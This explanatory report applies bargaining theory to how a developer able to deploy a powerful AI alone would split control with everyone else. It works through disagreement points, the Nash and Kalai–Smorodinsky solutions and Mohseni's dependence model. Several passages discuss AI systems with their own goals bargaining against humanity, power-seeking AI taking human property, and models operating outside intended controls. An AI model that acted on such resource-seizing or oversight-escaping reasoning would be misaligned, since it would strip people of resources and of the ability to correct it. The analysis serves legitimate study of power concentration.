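# How bargaining divides control of a powerful AI when one party could deploy it alone

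## The bargain and the terms needed to analyse it

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties who can gain from an agreement divide the gain. Economists developed it for cases such as wage talks and trade between nations, but it applies equally to control of a powerful AI system. Several parties may have a stake in what the system does, and they have to settle how far it will serve each party's aims. How much each can obtain depends heavily on what each would have if the talks failed. In that case, one party might be able to deploy the system alone and end up with nearly everything.

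Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, described two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. The joint system would have to compromise where the nations' wishes conflict, so they need a way to specify how much each nation's principles govern it. If they cannot agree, each may build its own system. Critch feared that this would lead to an arms race and leave each nation less time to make its system safe. Nobody will build the joint system unless each nation thinks joint deployment is better than going alone, so until then the question of whose values it ought to serve is moot. Companies, or a couple who share a domestic robot, can face the same problem.

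In Critch's case each nation can build a system, but the situation is more lopsided when only one party can. In this report, the developer is that party, whether a company or a state, and the others are everyone else with a stake in the AI's aims. Lone deployment means the developer runs the AI for its own ends without an agreement. Suppose the AI controls 100 units of resources and an agreement can divide all 100. If the developer deploys alone, it gets 90 units, the others get 8, and the resulting conflict wastes 2. These numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

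It is uncertain who might hold the developer's position in practice. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. Nonplus admits that the estimates rest largely on gut feeling, so the ranking of these routes is probably more reliable than the percentages.

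The usual example is a bargain between two great powers. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to share future resources, made while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain a decisive lead. Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

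The AI is not a party to this bargain. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humanity and AI systems that pursue their own goals, but adds that if AI remains a tool, the second party is the people who control it. The developer and the others are in that position. They do not need to negotiate formally for bargaining theory to apply. Mohseni requires only that the parties can want different things, that each can affect the other's payoff, and that the division depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

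### What the parties divide

The parties want influence over the AI's aims, and an obvious way to measure influence is by weights. An AI that serves two parties could maximise *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, where *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how much each party values an outcome, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each party counts. The parties would then bargain over the weights. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this approach for parties who have the same beliefs.

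*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that giving each party's utility a fixed weight can miss gains for both parties when their beliefs differ. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the even split. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet, because the cake's colour doesn't affect how much either of them values cake. To capture all such gains, the robot must shift weight towards the party whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

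That complication goes away if the developer and the others have the same beliefs, but another remains. If each side values every unit of resources equally, an AI that puts 51% of the weight on the developer gives the developer all 100 units, and an AI that puts 49% on the developer gives it none. At exactly 50%, every way of dividing the 100 units scores the same. Critch noted the general problem that where the boundary of possible outcomes is flat, the weights identify only the flat stretch and not a point on it.

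Dividing the resources directly is simpler. A party that holds 30 units of resources has the AI use them for that party's ends. These units stand in for influence, but they leave out some things, such as a right to correct the AI later, which may matter a good deal to the other parties and has no obvious size in units.

### Payoffs, possible agreements and the disagreement point

A utility is a number that represents how much a party values an outcome, including an uncertain one. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the founding paper of the modern theory, based these numbers on choices between gambles. A coin toss between two outcomes has a utility midway between theirs. In the running example, utility is the number of units, so the developer is indifferent between 90 units for certain and a 90% chance of all 100.

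That is a strong assumption, and one of Forethought's calculations shows how much it affects the result. Two powers with even odds of winning can race for 10,000 units, with 1 unit for the loser, or agree to take 5,000 each. If each cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings (logarithmic utility), the race is worth the same as 100 guaranteed units, so the deal is far better. With linear payoffs, the race is worth 5,000.5 units and neither power would sign. Parties with linear payoffs gain nothing from reducing risk, so in the running example they benefit from an agreement only because it avoids waste.

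The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement could produce. For the developer and the others, it consists of all pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to 100 or less. With the developer's payoff listed first, it includes (40, 60) and also (40, 50), which wastes 10 units. The parties may also agree to a lottery, such as a coin toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100), which is worth (50, 50) to them.

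An agreement is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other agreement would make one party better off without hurting the other. In the example, that means the two payoffs add up to 100. Even the split (100, 0) is efficient. Critch similarly observed that a policy of serving one of his two nations and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal, though nobody would expect both to sign it.

They would not sign because each has something to fall back on. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the two sides get if they reach no agreement, here (90, 8). Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that any single party can bring about disagreement by refusing, whereas every other outcome needs everyone's consent. Neither side will therefore accept less than its disagreement payoff.

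The disagreement point does not show what a party had before the talks. It may be lower than the no-interaction baseline, which is what a party would have if the other side did not exist. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees only the disagreement payoff, so an agreement can be peaceful and efficient and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. The others' 8 units may well be an example. Nash's 1950 paper avoided this problem by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, which lone deployment plainly violates. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

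The bargain can be drawn on a graph, with the developer's units on the horizontal axis and the others' units on the vertical axis. The efficient agreements form a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). The disagreement point, (90, 8), lies just inside that line, close to the developer's end. The line is 2 units to the right of this point, at (92, 8), and 2 units above it, at (90, 10). The only efficient agreements that both sides can accept lie between those two places on the line, a stretch that makes up 2% of its length. An equal division, (50, 50), is far outside that stretch.

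The surplus is the total payoff under an agreement minus the sum of the disagreement payoffs, or 100 − (90 + 8) = 2 units. The two sides' payoffs can be added here only because both are measured in units of the same resource.

Both sides would rather be on that stretch than at (90, 8), but they disagree about where. Baumann (2022) points out in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that when artificial agents can share a surplus in many ways, it is no longer obvious what "cooperate" means. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point, and the best-known are those of Nash and of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky.

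### A share of the surplus and a share of everything

People easily confuse the fraction of the surplus a party captures with the fraction of the total it ends up holding. If the developer captures a fraction *f* of the surplus, it holds 90 + 2*f* units.

| Developer's fraction of the surplus | Developer holds | Others hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 |
| Half | 91 | 9 |
| Nine tenths | 91.8 | 8.2 |
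| All | 92 | 8 |

A developer that splits the surplus evenly still holds 91 of the 100 units. Only 2 units are open to bargaining, however hard either side pushes. The same even split gives a very different result if the disagreement point changes. If deploying alone would bring the developer only 50 units and the others still 8, the surplus would be 42, and splitting it evenly would give the developer 71 units in total and the others 29.

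*Split the Pie* (Nalebuff, 2023) argues that negotiators should divide the gain from agreeing, but routinely divide the total instead. In one example, Anju can earn $50 in interest on her own money and Bharat $400 on his, while together they can earn $750, so agreeing adds $300. Both are equally necessary to that $300, so Nalebuff gives each of them $150 of it, for totals of $200 and $550. Most people divide the whole $750 in proportion to what each invests, which gives Anju $150 and Bharat $600.

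The argument helps the weaker side, though not by much when the surplus is small. Dividing all 100 units in proportion to the disagreement payoffs would give the developer about 91.84 units and the others 8.16. Splitting the surplus evenly gives the others 9, so they gain 1 unit from the deal instead of about 0.16. Nalebuff goes further and holds that, correctly understood, both sides always have equal power in a negotiation. This is true at most of power over the surplus, because the developer would get 90 units even without a deal.

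The surplus does not always split evenly. One side may get more because it is more patient or better able to commit to a position. A party's bargaining weight is the fraction of the surplus it gets, which depends on factors like these and not on the disagreement point. The developer in the third row of the table has a bargaining weight of 0.9.

### Predicting a bargain and recommending one

A rule that picks (91, 9) can serve as a forecast of what the parties will agree on or as advice about what they should agree on. Kıbrıs calls these the positive and the normative interpretations and reads Nash as proposing the positive one. Nash's 1950 wording supports both. He describes the solution as the amount of satisfaction each person "should expect to get", but also as representing the agreements that the two might accept as "fair bargains". The efficiency requirement can be defended under either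 interpretation, because rational parties will not leave 2 units unclaimed and an arbitrator should not let them.

The objections to (91, 9) depend on whether it is read as a forecast or as advice. As a forecast, it is wrong if a developer that is under less pressure to settle quickly ends up with 91.8. Nash also assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and it is hard to believe that all of this holds for a company or a state facing everyone else. These objections don't apply to (91, 9) as advice, but someone then has to explain why a fair division should start from 90 and 8.

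As Kıbrıs notes, the theory gives the same answer to any two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point, however else they differ, and critics have objected to this. An even split of the surplus is (91, 9) whether the developer gets 90 without a deal because it built something very productive or because it is ready to disable everyone else's systems. Ignoring this difference may be harmless in a forecast, since a threat that a party would really carry out affects the outcome whether or not it is moral, but it is a serious gap in a recommendation.

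Advice on how to split a surplus sometimes predicts the outcome because the parties accept the advice. Nalebuff tells of a house owner who could save a $40,000 agent's fee by selling directly to the tenant, Nalebuff's mother. The owner first claimed more than half of the saving because the market was hot, but agreed to split it evenly after hearing the argument about the surplus. This is a single case, and a developer with 90 units in hand may be harder to persuade.

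Working out what each side would get therefore takes several steps. The analyst first estimates the payoffs without an agreement, which account for 98 of the 100 units in the example, and then calculates how the parties split the other two. The next step is to check whether either side can improve its position with a threat, whether the developer collects its 90 units during the talks or only by walking out, and whether a rival developer could act first. The analyst also has to ask whether the parties can strike the deal in time and whether the developer will keep it once the AI is running. The last step is to judge whether anyone should want a rule that rewards a party for being able to take 90 units alone.

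## Estimating what each side gets without an agreement

The running example assumes a known disagreement point of 90 units for the developer and 8 for the others. In practice, an analyst would have to estimate both numbers, and an error of 10 units in either would matter far more than how the two sides split the surplus of 2. The estimates depend on how much the developer can produce alone, how much the others can make the developer lose, how much the others would lose, and how likely lone deployment is to succeed.

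The analyst also has to decide what "no agreement" means. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two bargaining models. In one, the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other, because the talks might break down. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, both models lead to the Nash solution, but only if the analyst picks the right disagreement point. In the AI case, no agreement means that the talks have ended and the developer has deployed the AI alone.

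### What the developer could do alone

The analyst has to estimate how much the developer could still get out of the AI if the others withdrew everything they supply, including chips, electricity, data centres and staff. For a company in 2026, the answer may be very little. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic runs its models in cloud providers' data centres and has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing. But its dependence on human engineers is falling. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research.

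The analyst should look for the input whose loss would do the most damage and ask how long the developer would take to replace it. Averaging the developer's dependence across inputs would be a mistake, because a developer that needs nobody to write its code still can't deploy if its suppliers switch off the machines. A state with its own data centres and power stations would be in a much stronger position than a company that rents them.

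The others may also be able to do damage beyond withdrawing what they supply. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company restored access about two weeks later, after promising to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

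A government can evidently impose a cost on a developer within hours. But most of that cost was lost business, and a developer that runs the AI for its own ends may not need customers. Such an order would lower that developer's disagreement payoff only to the extent that it stopped the developer from using the AI.

Estimates should discount legal powers further because their reach is uncertain. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded that the law's reach depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities help both sides. A developer that already controls a very powerful AI might also refuse to comply.

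So far the example has treated the developer's 90 units from lone deployment as certain. Suppose instead that lone deployment works 80% of the time, and that a failed attempt leaves the developer with 20 units and the others with 60, and wastes the remaining 20. The developer can then expect 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 units without an agreement, and the others 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 60 = 18.4. The surplus grows from 2 units to 5.6, and splitting it evenly gives the developer 78.8 units and the others 21.2. The one-in-five chance of failure therefore lowers the developer's share under an agreement by about 12 units, from 91.

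Only failures that an agreement would prevent have this effect. If the AI has a 10% chance of going wrong and leaving everyone with nothing, no matter who deploys it, every payoff falls by a tenth and each side's share of the total stays the same. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned behaviour inside the company could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". Some of that risk would remain under an agreement, but an agreement might reduce it if a developer acting alone would be in more of a hurry.

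### A model of dependence and conflict

Mohseni combines most of these quantities in one model, but the model does not include a separate probability that lone deployment fails. Its parties are humanity and AI. Below, I replace the AI with the developer and humanity with the other parties, which Mohseni allows if AI remains a tool.

The others receive a share *x* of all resources and the developer keeps 1 − *x*. At full productivity, the developer turns each unit of resources into κ units of output, where κ is its capability. It reaches full productivity only if the others get at least the upkeep share, which is what they need to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, its productivity drops to a fraction θ of the full level. θ measures the developer's independence, from 0, where it can produce nothing without the others, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

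The others' payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, they held everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, so they need only a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before. If AI makes people ten times as productive, 10 of the 100 units are enough.

If bargaining fails, the others lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff. A war could cause this loss, but so could a developer whose AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. The developer also loses output equal to a fraction γ of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. If it cares nothing for the others, its disagreement payoff is therefore κ(θ − γ).

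The model also includes bargaining power, *p*, which covers advantages such as patience and speed that aren't part of the disagreement point, much like the bargaining weight in the running example. It also includes care, α, which is the weight the developer puts on the others' payoff. The developer puts the remaining 1 − α on its own output.

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, independence, bargaining power and the others' losses all rise, while γ falls. The assumption about γ is plausible because the same damage is a smaller share of a larger output. If the others can destroy 5 units, a developer that could produce 100 loses 5%, but one that could produce 1,000 loses only 0.5%. None of these trends follows from the model, and an analyst who doubts one can enter different numbers.

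### When leverage is enough

Take a developer with no care for the others. If it leaves them a share *x* that covers their upkeep, it produces κ(1 − *x*). If it walks away, it gets κ(θ − γ). It will agree only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ − γ, which means that *x* must be less than 1 − θ + γ. The others end up better off than before AI only if *x* is greater than the share they need, 1/*s*. Both can be true only if

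1/*s* < (1 − θ) + γ.

A suitable agreement exists only if the share the others need and the upkeep share are each smaller than the developer's dependence on the others plus the loss they can impose on it. Capability, κ, doesn't affect these conditions because it multiplies both what the developer gets with an agreement and what it gets without one. In this model, a more capable developer is no harder to bargain with unless it also becomes more independent or harder to hurt.

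Suppose independence is 0.9 and people have become ten times as productive, so that the others need 10 units. If they can't impose any cost, the developer gets 90 units alone and will give up less than 10, so the condition narrowly fails. If they can impose a cost of 0.05, the developer gets 85 units alone and will give up any amount less than 15. An agreement that leaves the others with 12 units would then make them better off than before AI, and the developer would prefer it to a fight.

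However, the developer would be better off if the others didn't exist, because it would have 90 units instead of the 88 it keeps under that agreement. Mohseni therefore doesn't count a relationship that rests only on imposed costs as mutualism, which requires both parties to be better off than they would be without each other.

In the running example, the developer gets 90 units without an agreement, after the costs of conflict, so it will never concede more than 10. If the others need 10 units to be as well off as they were before AI, no efficient agreement can make them better off than they were then, and an even split of the surplus leaves them a little worse off, with 9.

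Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good result either, because a developer with strong bargaining power can hold the others close to the least they would accept. With independence still at 0.9, the imposed cost at 0.05 and the needed share at 10 units, the others would accept anything above about 3.8 units if conflict would cost them half their pre-AI payoff. If their upkeep takes 5 units, a developer with all the bargaining power gives them 5. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. Dependence was high enough for a mutually beneficial agreement in 62.3% of them, but the agreement reached without any care was mutually beneficial in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the values and are not probabilities.

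### Suppliers who can be replaced

The calculation so far treats the others as one party, which overstates their leverage if they can't act together. Suppose they are two identical groups that would each have 4 units without an agreement, and the developer needs an input that either group can supply. If one group asks for 7 units, the other can ask for 6 and make the deal instead. Each has a reason to undercut the other until they are asking for only 4, which is what each would have had anyway. Mohseni proves that this happens however much the developer needs the input, because it can get the input from either group.

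AI developers can themselves be replaced. After Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and some smaller firms, so it may depend heavily on cloud providers as a group but much less on any one of them. Mohseni's result probably doesn't fully apply to these providers, because they are not identical and a developer would struggle to replace a large one quickly when computing capacity is scarce.

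Suppliers keep their leverage if they bargain jointly or if one of them controls something the developer can't get elsewhere. The benefit then goes to whoever has that control, which may not be the public. In one of Mohseni's computed cases, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays above its pre-AI level without any care from the AI until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs care of 0.81 to stay above theirs even at an independence of 0.5. Much of this gap comes from assuming that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they had the same bargaining power as the elite and no more to lose, they would need no care at that independence.

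Competition among several AIs for human help has the opposite effect and increases what humans can get in return. But an AI that cares only about its own output will give up no more than the help is worth to it, and that value falls to zero as the AI's independence approaches 1.

### When only care is left

At full independence, the developer gains nothing from the others' cooperation. If they also can't impose any cost on it, anything it leaves them is a loss to it, and a developer that doesn't care about them has no reason to leave them what they need. Legal rights may help only before that point. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims would let humans and AIs make many small, mutually beneficial trades, but they set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from humans and risk nothing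 by attacking them. Mohseni adds that such rights support trade only while the stronger party gains more from trading than from breaking the rules. Companies and states already have these rights, so for a human developer the open question is whether anyone could still enforce the rules against it. Effective enforcement is a cost the others can impose, so it is part of γ.

Without enforcement, the developer has to value the others' welfare for its own sake, and the model shows roughly how much. Leaving them the share they need costs the developer κ/*s* units of output and gives them a payoff of 0.63. This is worthwhile for the developer only if 0.63α is greater than (1 − α)κ/*s*, so

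α > (κ/*s*) / (κ/*s* + 0.63).

With *s* still at 10, this lower bound is about 0.61 at a capability of 10 and 0.94 at a capability of 100. It holds for every bargaining solution. If the developer also has all the bargaining power, the required care rises to about 0.73 and 0.96.

These figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so they do not mean that a developer has to be 94% altruistic. Mohseni claims more generally that the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, for any fixed choice of units.

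That claim rests on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The premise is that, as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the stronger party rises without limit relative to its value to the others. It is usually supported by instrumental convergence, the idea that resources are useful for so many goals that an AI will probably seek them whatever it ultimately wants. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies this idea to property, arguing that a power-seeking AI would want property that humans hold and might steal it.

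This is not enough to establish the premise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows, more carefully, that if an agent gains new options while its old ones stay available, take no more resources to use and keep their value, the best outcome it can expect does not get worse, though it may not get better. The paper concludes only that resources can be useful for some objectives in some environments, not that their value rises without limit.

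The estimate also depends on each side's goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, with closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. Extreme amounts of resources would help with many open-ended goals but add little to closed-ended ones. A human developer could have either kind. Owners who want a comfortable life would run out of uses for resources long before they had 90 units, whereas a government trying to stay ahead of every rival, or a founder who wants to shape the distant future, might never run out.

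Mohseni tested how much the results depend on the premise that goals are insatiable. He solved every combination of values again, with the value of the AI's output no longer rising with capability. About 42% of combinations required care of 0.9 or more in the first set of runs, and none did in the second. The fraction that required no care was 36.8% both times. So the condition on leverage holds whether or not goals are insatiable, but the need for nearly perfect care depends entirely on that premise.

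The others might also become easier to satisfy. If their productivity rises tenfold along with the developer's capability, from 10 to 100, they need only 1 unit instead of 10, and the lower bound on care goes back to 0.61. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it can continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. People may also value being able to correct the AI so highly that no amount of consumption would make up for losing that ability. In that case, an independent AI with strong bargaining power must care about them to some degree even if its own goals are modest, and this requirement does not grow with capability.

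### Errors in filling in the disagreement point

The disagreement payoff is what a party would get if the talks failed, and a common error is to enter the no-interaction baseline in its place. If the talks failed, the developer would get 90 units and the others 8, so an agreement could gain them the remaining 2 of the 100 units. The others may feel entitled to the 10 units that would restore their pre-AI position, but an analyst who enters 10 for them will wrongly conclude that there is nothing to negotiate, because 90 and 10 add up to 100. The baseline and the disagreement payoff are equal only if the others lose nothing when talks fail, which Mohseni allows is possible if the developer can get all it wants without taking anything they have.

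Making the same mistake when estimating the developer's outcome hurts the others. With an imposed cost of 0.05, the developer would have 90 units if the others did not exist but only 85 if they fought. An analyst who enters 90 will conclude that the others can get at most 10 units, when the developer would give up almost 15. Either side may also be able to change these costs by committing to a threat, and the others may be able to halt the project while the developer still needs them. Both possibilities need a separate analysis.

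Another error is to count a hoped-for outcome as a secure one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how quickly a seemingly secure position can change. Nolan reports that in August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with the company against the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Any estimate of what either side could count on without a deal should have given some weight to both results from the start.

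The others' 8 units need the same scrutiny. They may be resources that the others could defend, or they may be what the developer has said it would leave them. Suppose they are only a promise, the developer is equally likely to keep it or to take everything, and conflict still wastes 2 units. The disagreement point is then (94, 4) instead of (90, 8). The surplus is still 2 units, but an even split of it now leaves the others with 5 units instead of 9.

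## Calculating the split when the disagreement point is fixed

Suppose the disagreement point is (90, 8) and neither side can change it. Many rules could divide the surplus of 2 units. Nash chose a set of axioms, which are requirements that a rule should meet in every bargaining problem, and proved that only one rule meets them all. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later did the same with a different set. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* states both sets formally. They share three axioms and differ in the fourth.

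### The Nash solution

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the developer gets *x* units and the others get *y*, that product is (*x* − 90)(*y* − 8). An efficient agreement divides all 100 units, so the gains add up to 2. If the developer gains *a*, the others gain 2 − *a*, and the product *a*(2 − *a*) is largest when *a* is 1. The developer therefore gets 91 units and the others get 9, which gives a product of 1. The product would be 0.75 at (91.5, 8.5) and 0 at (92, 8).

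Because the rule multiplies the gains, the percentage change in each gain determines whether a transfer raises the product. At (91.5, 8.5), moving 0.1 units from the developer to the others would raise the product, because it would cut the developer's gain by about 7% and increase theirs by 20%. At (91, 9), a very small transfer cuts one side's gain by the same percentage as it increases the other's.

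Nash did not assume this formula but derived it from four axioms:

- *Efficiency.* The rule never picks an agreement if another one would make both sides better off.
- *Symmetry.* If the two sides are in interchangeable positions, they get equal payoffs. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- *Scale invariance.* Measuring one side's payoff from a different zero, or in different units, does not change which agreement the rule picks.
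- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some agreements become unavailable, but the one the rule would have picked does not, the rule still picks it.

In the running example, the proof starts by measuring each side's payoff as a gain over the disagreement point, which scale invariance permits. The set of possible agreements is not symmetric, because the developer could lose as much as 90 units and the others only 8. But we can make it symmetric by adding agreements that are bad for the others, without adding any in which the gains total more than 2. In this larger set, efficiency and symmetry together require a gain of 1 for each side. That agreement is also in the original set, so by independence it must be the solution there too.

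To prove the general case, Nash also rescales the payoffs so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. No agreement can then have gains that total more than 2, because a suitable lottery between such an agreement and (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. The set of possible agreements therefore fits inside a symmetric set with the same upper limit on total gains, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

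The gains are equal in the running example only because both sides count the same units. In an example of Nash's, Bill and Jack have no money and barter nine objects. The trade that maximizes the product of their gains gives Bill 12 and Jack 5, each on his own utility scale. The scales are arbitrary, and doubling all of Jack's numbers would lead to the same trade, so these gains don't show that Bill did better. When the parties can also pay each other in money and value it linearly, the solution gives them equal money profits. The same reasoning applies to the running example, with units of resources in place of money.

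### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Most criticism of Nash's axioms is about independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a side gives up a very good option, perhaps that should affect the final agreement, even though nobody expected that option to be chosen.

Suppose the AI can partly serve both sides' goals at once, so that one side's gain isn't an equal loss to the other. Each side could gain at most 10 over the disagreement point, and the best even-handed compromise gives each of them 7.5. On a graph of the gains, with the developer's listed first, the efficient agreements run in straight lines from (0, 10) to (7.5, 7.5) and on to (10, 0). The Nash solution is (7.5, 7.5). Now suppose the AI gets better at serving both sides, so that the efficient agreements run in a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 7). Every old agreement is still available, so for any given gain to the developer, the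 others can gain at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), which gives the others 0.5 less than they got before the AI improved.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with individual monotonicity, an axiom that rules this out. If the developer's highest possible payoff stays the same, and the most the others could get doesn't fall at any payoff the developer might receive, then the others must end up no worse off. The same applies with the sides reversed.

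Only one rule satisfies these four axioms. It picks the efficient agreement that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. A side's largest possible gain is what it would gain if the other side got only its disagreement payoff. In the example of the improving AI, this rule also starts at (7.5, 7.5), but it then moves to about (7.7, 7.7), so both sides benefit.

In the running example, each side could gain at most 2 units, the developer at (92, 8) and the others at (90, 10). If each side gets half of its largest possible gain, the developer has 91 units and the others have 9, the same split as under the Nash solution.

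The two rules had to give the same split here. The agreements both sides could accept form a triangle with corners at (90, 8), (92, 8) and (90, 10). Rachmilevitch notes that on any such triangle, a rule that satisfies the three shared axioms gives each side at least half of its largest possible gain, and only the midpoint of the efficient edge does that. As long as payoffs are linear, the split is the same whether independence or monotonicity is the better axiom.

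### A bound on every acceptable agreement

Even without any of these axioms, the developer's share must be close to 91, because neither side will accept less than its disagreement payoff. The developer must get at least 90 units, and at most 92 so that the others get at least 8. More generally, if the developer would get *D* units without an agreement and the others would get *O*, the developer's share must be between *D* and 100 − *O*. The width of that range is the surplus, 100 − *D* − *O*.

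This argument requires only that each side cares about its own units and refuses any deal it expects to be worse than no deal. It holds even if the agreement is inefficient or unfair, or one side is more skilled than the other. Replacing one rule with another can therefore move the developer's holding by at most 2 units.

Changing the disagreement point can move the split much further. If the sides divide the surplus evenly, the developer gets (100 + *D* − *O*)/2 units, where *D* is its disagreement payoff and *O* is the other side's. Each one-unit drop in *D* therefore reduces the developer's share by half a unit.

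| Disagreement point | Range for the developer | Developer, even split | Others, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 8) | 90 to 92 | 91 | 9 |
| (90, 4) | 90 to 96 | 93 | 7 |
| (80, 8) | 80 to 92 | 86 | 14 |
| (50, 8) | 50 to 92 | 71 | 29 |

If the developer's disagreement payoff falls from 90 to 80, an even split of the surplus brings the others' total to 14 units. At 90, no rule could have given them more than 10. The range of possible splits also widens from 2 units to 12, so the choice of rule matters more as lone deployment becomes less attractive.

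The disagreement point rules out unacceptable agreements, and it also strengthens the position of a party that stands to gain little from agreeing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) make this point in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, which applies bargaining theory to a person torn between moral theories. In the running example, though, the disagreement point affects the split almost entirely by ruling out unacceptable agreements.

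The limits of 90 and 92 depend on what each side believes it would get in a conflict, so they shift if the two sides disagree about who would win. They also depend on the developer wanting every unit it can get.

### Where the two solutions differ

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can give different splits when one side values each extra unit less than the last. Suppose that if the developer deploys alone, the conflict destroys a fraction *g* of the resources, the developer keeps the rest, and the others get nothing. The developer still values units linearly, but the others' payoff is the square root of their share, so they need four times the share to double their payoff.

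Let *t* be the share that an agreement gives the others. The developer gains *g* − *t* and the others gain √*t*. The Nash solution maximises (*g* − *t*)√*t*. Setting the derivative to zero gives *g* − *t* = 2*t*, so the others get *g*/3.

For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the developer's largest possible gain is *g* and the others' is √*g*. Both sides get the same fraction of these when

1 − *t*/*g* = √(*t*/*g*).

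The solution is √(*t*/*g*) = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, so the others get about 0.38*g*. Each side reaches 62% of its largest possible gain. Under the Nash solution, the developer reaches 67% and the others 58%.

With linear payoffs, the others would receive *g*/2 under either rule. They do worse here because the first few units give them much of what they could gain. A square-root payoff also makes the others dislike risk, so they would take a small certain share over an even chance of a much larger one.

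If the conflict would destroy 10 of the 100 units, the others get 3.3 units under Nash and 3.8 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. If it would destroy only 2, they get 0.67 and 0.76. Both amounts go to zero as *g* does, so neither solution gives the others anything if the developer can take everything without loss, however much the others need their first unit.

The gap between the rules almost disappears if the others start with something. With the disagreement point back at (90, 8) and the others still valuing units by their square root, both solutions give them about 8.99 units instead of 9, because a square root is nearly a straight line between 8 and 10 units.

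### A developer that has enough

The developer's preferences can affect the split far more than the choice of rule. Suppose the developer places no value on units beyond the first 60. It would still control 90 units if it acted alone, but its disagreement payoff would be only 60. An agreement could give it 60 units and the others 40. The others would gain 32 units, and the developer would lose nothing it cares about.

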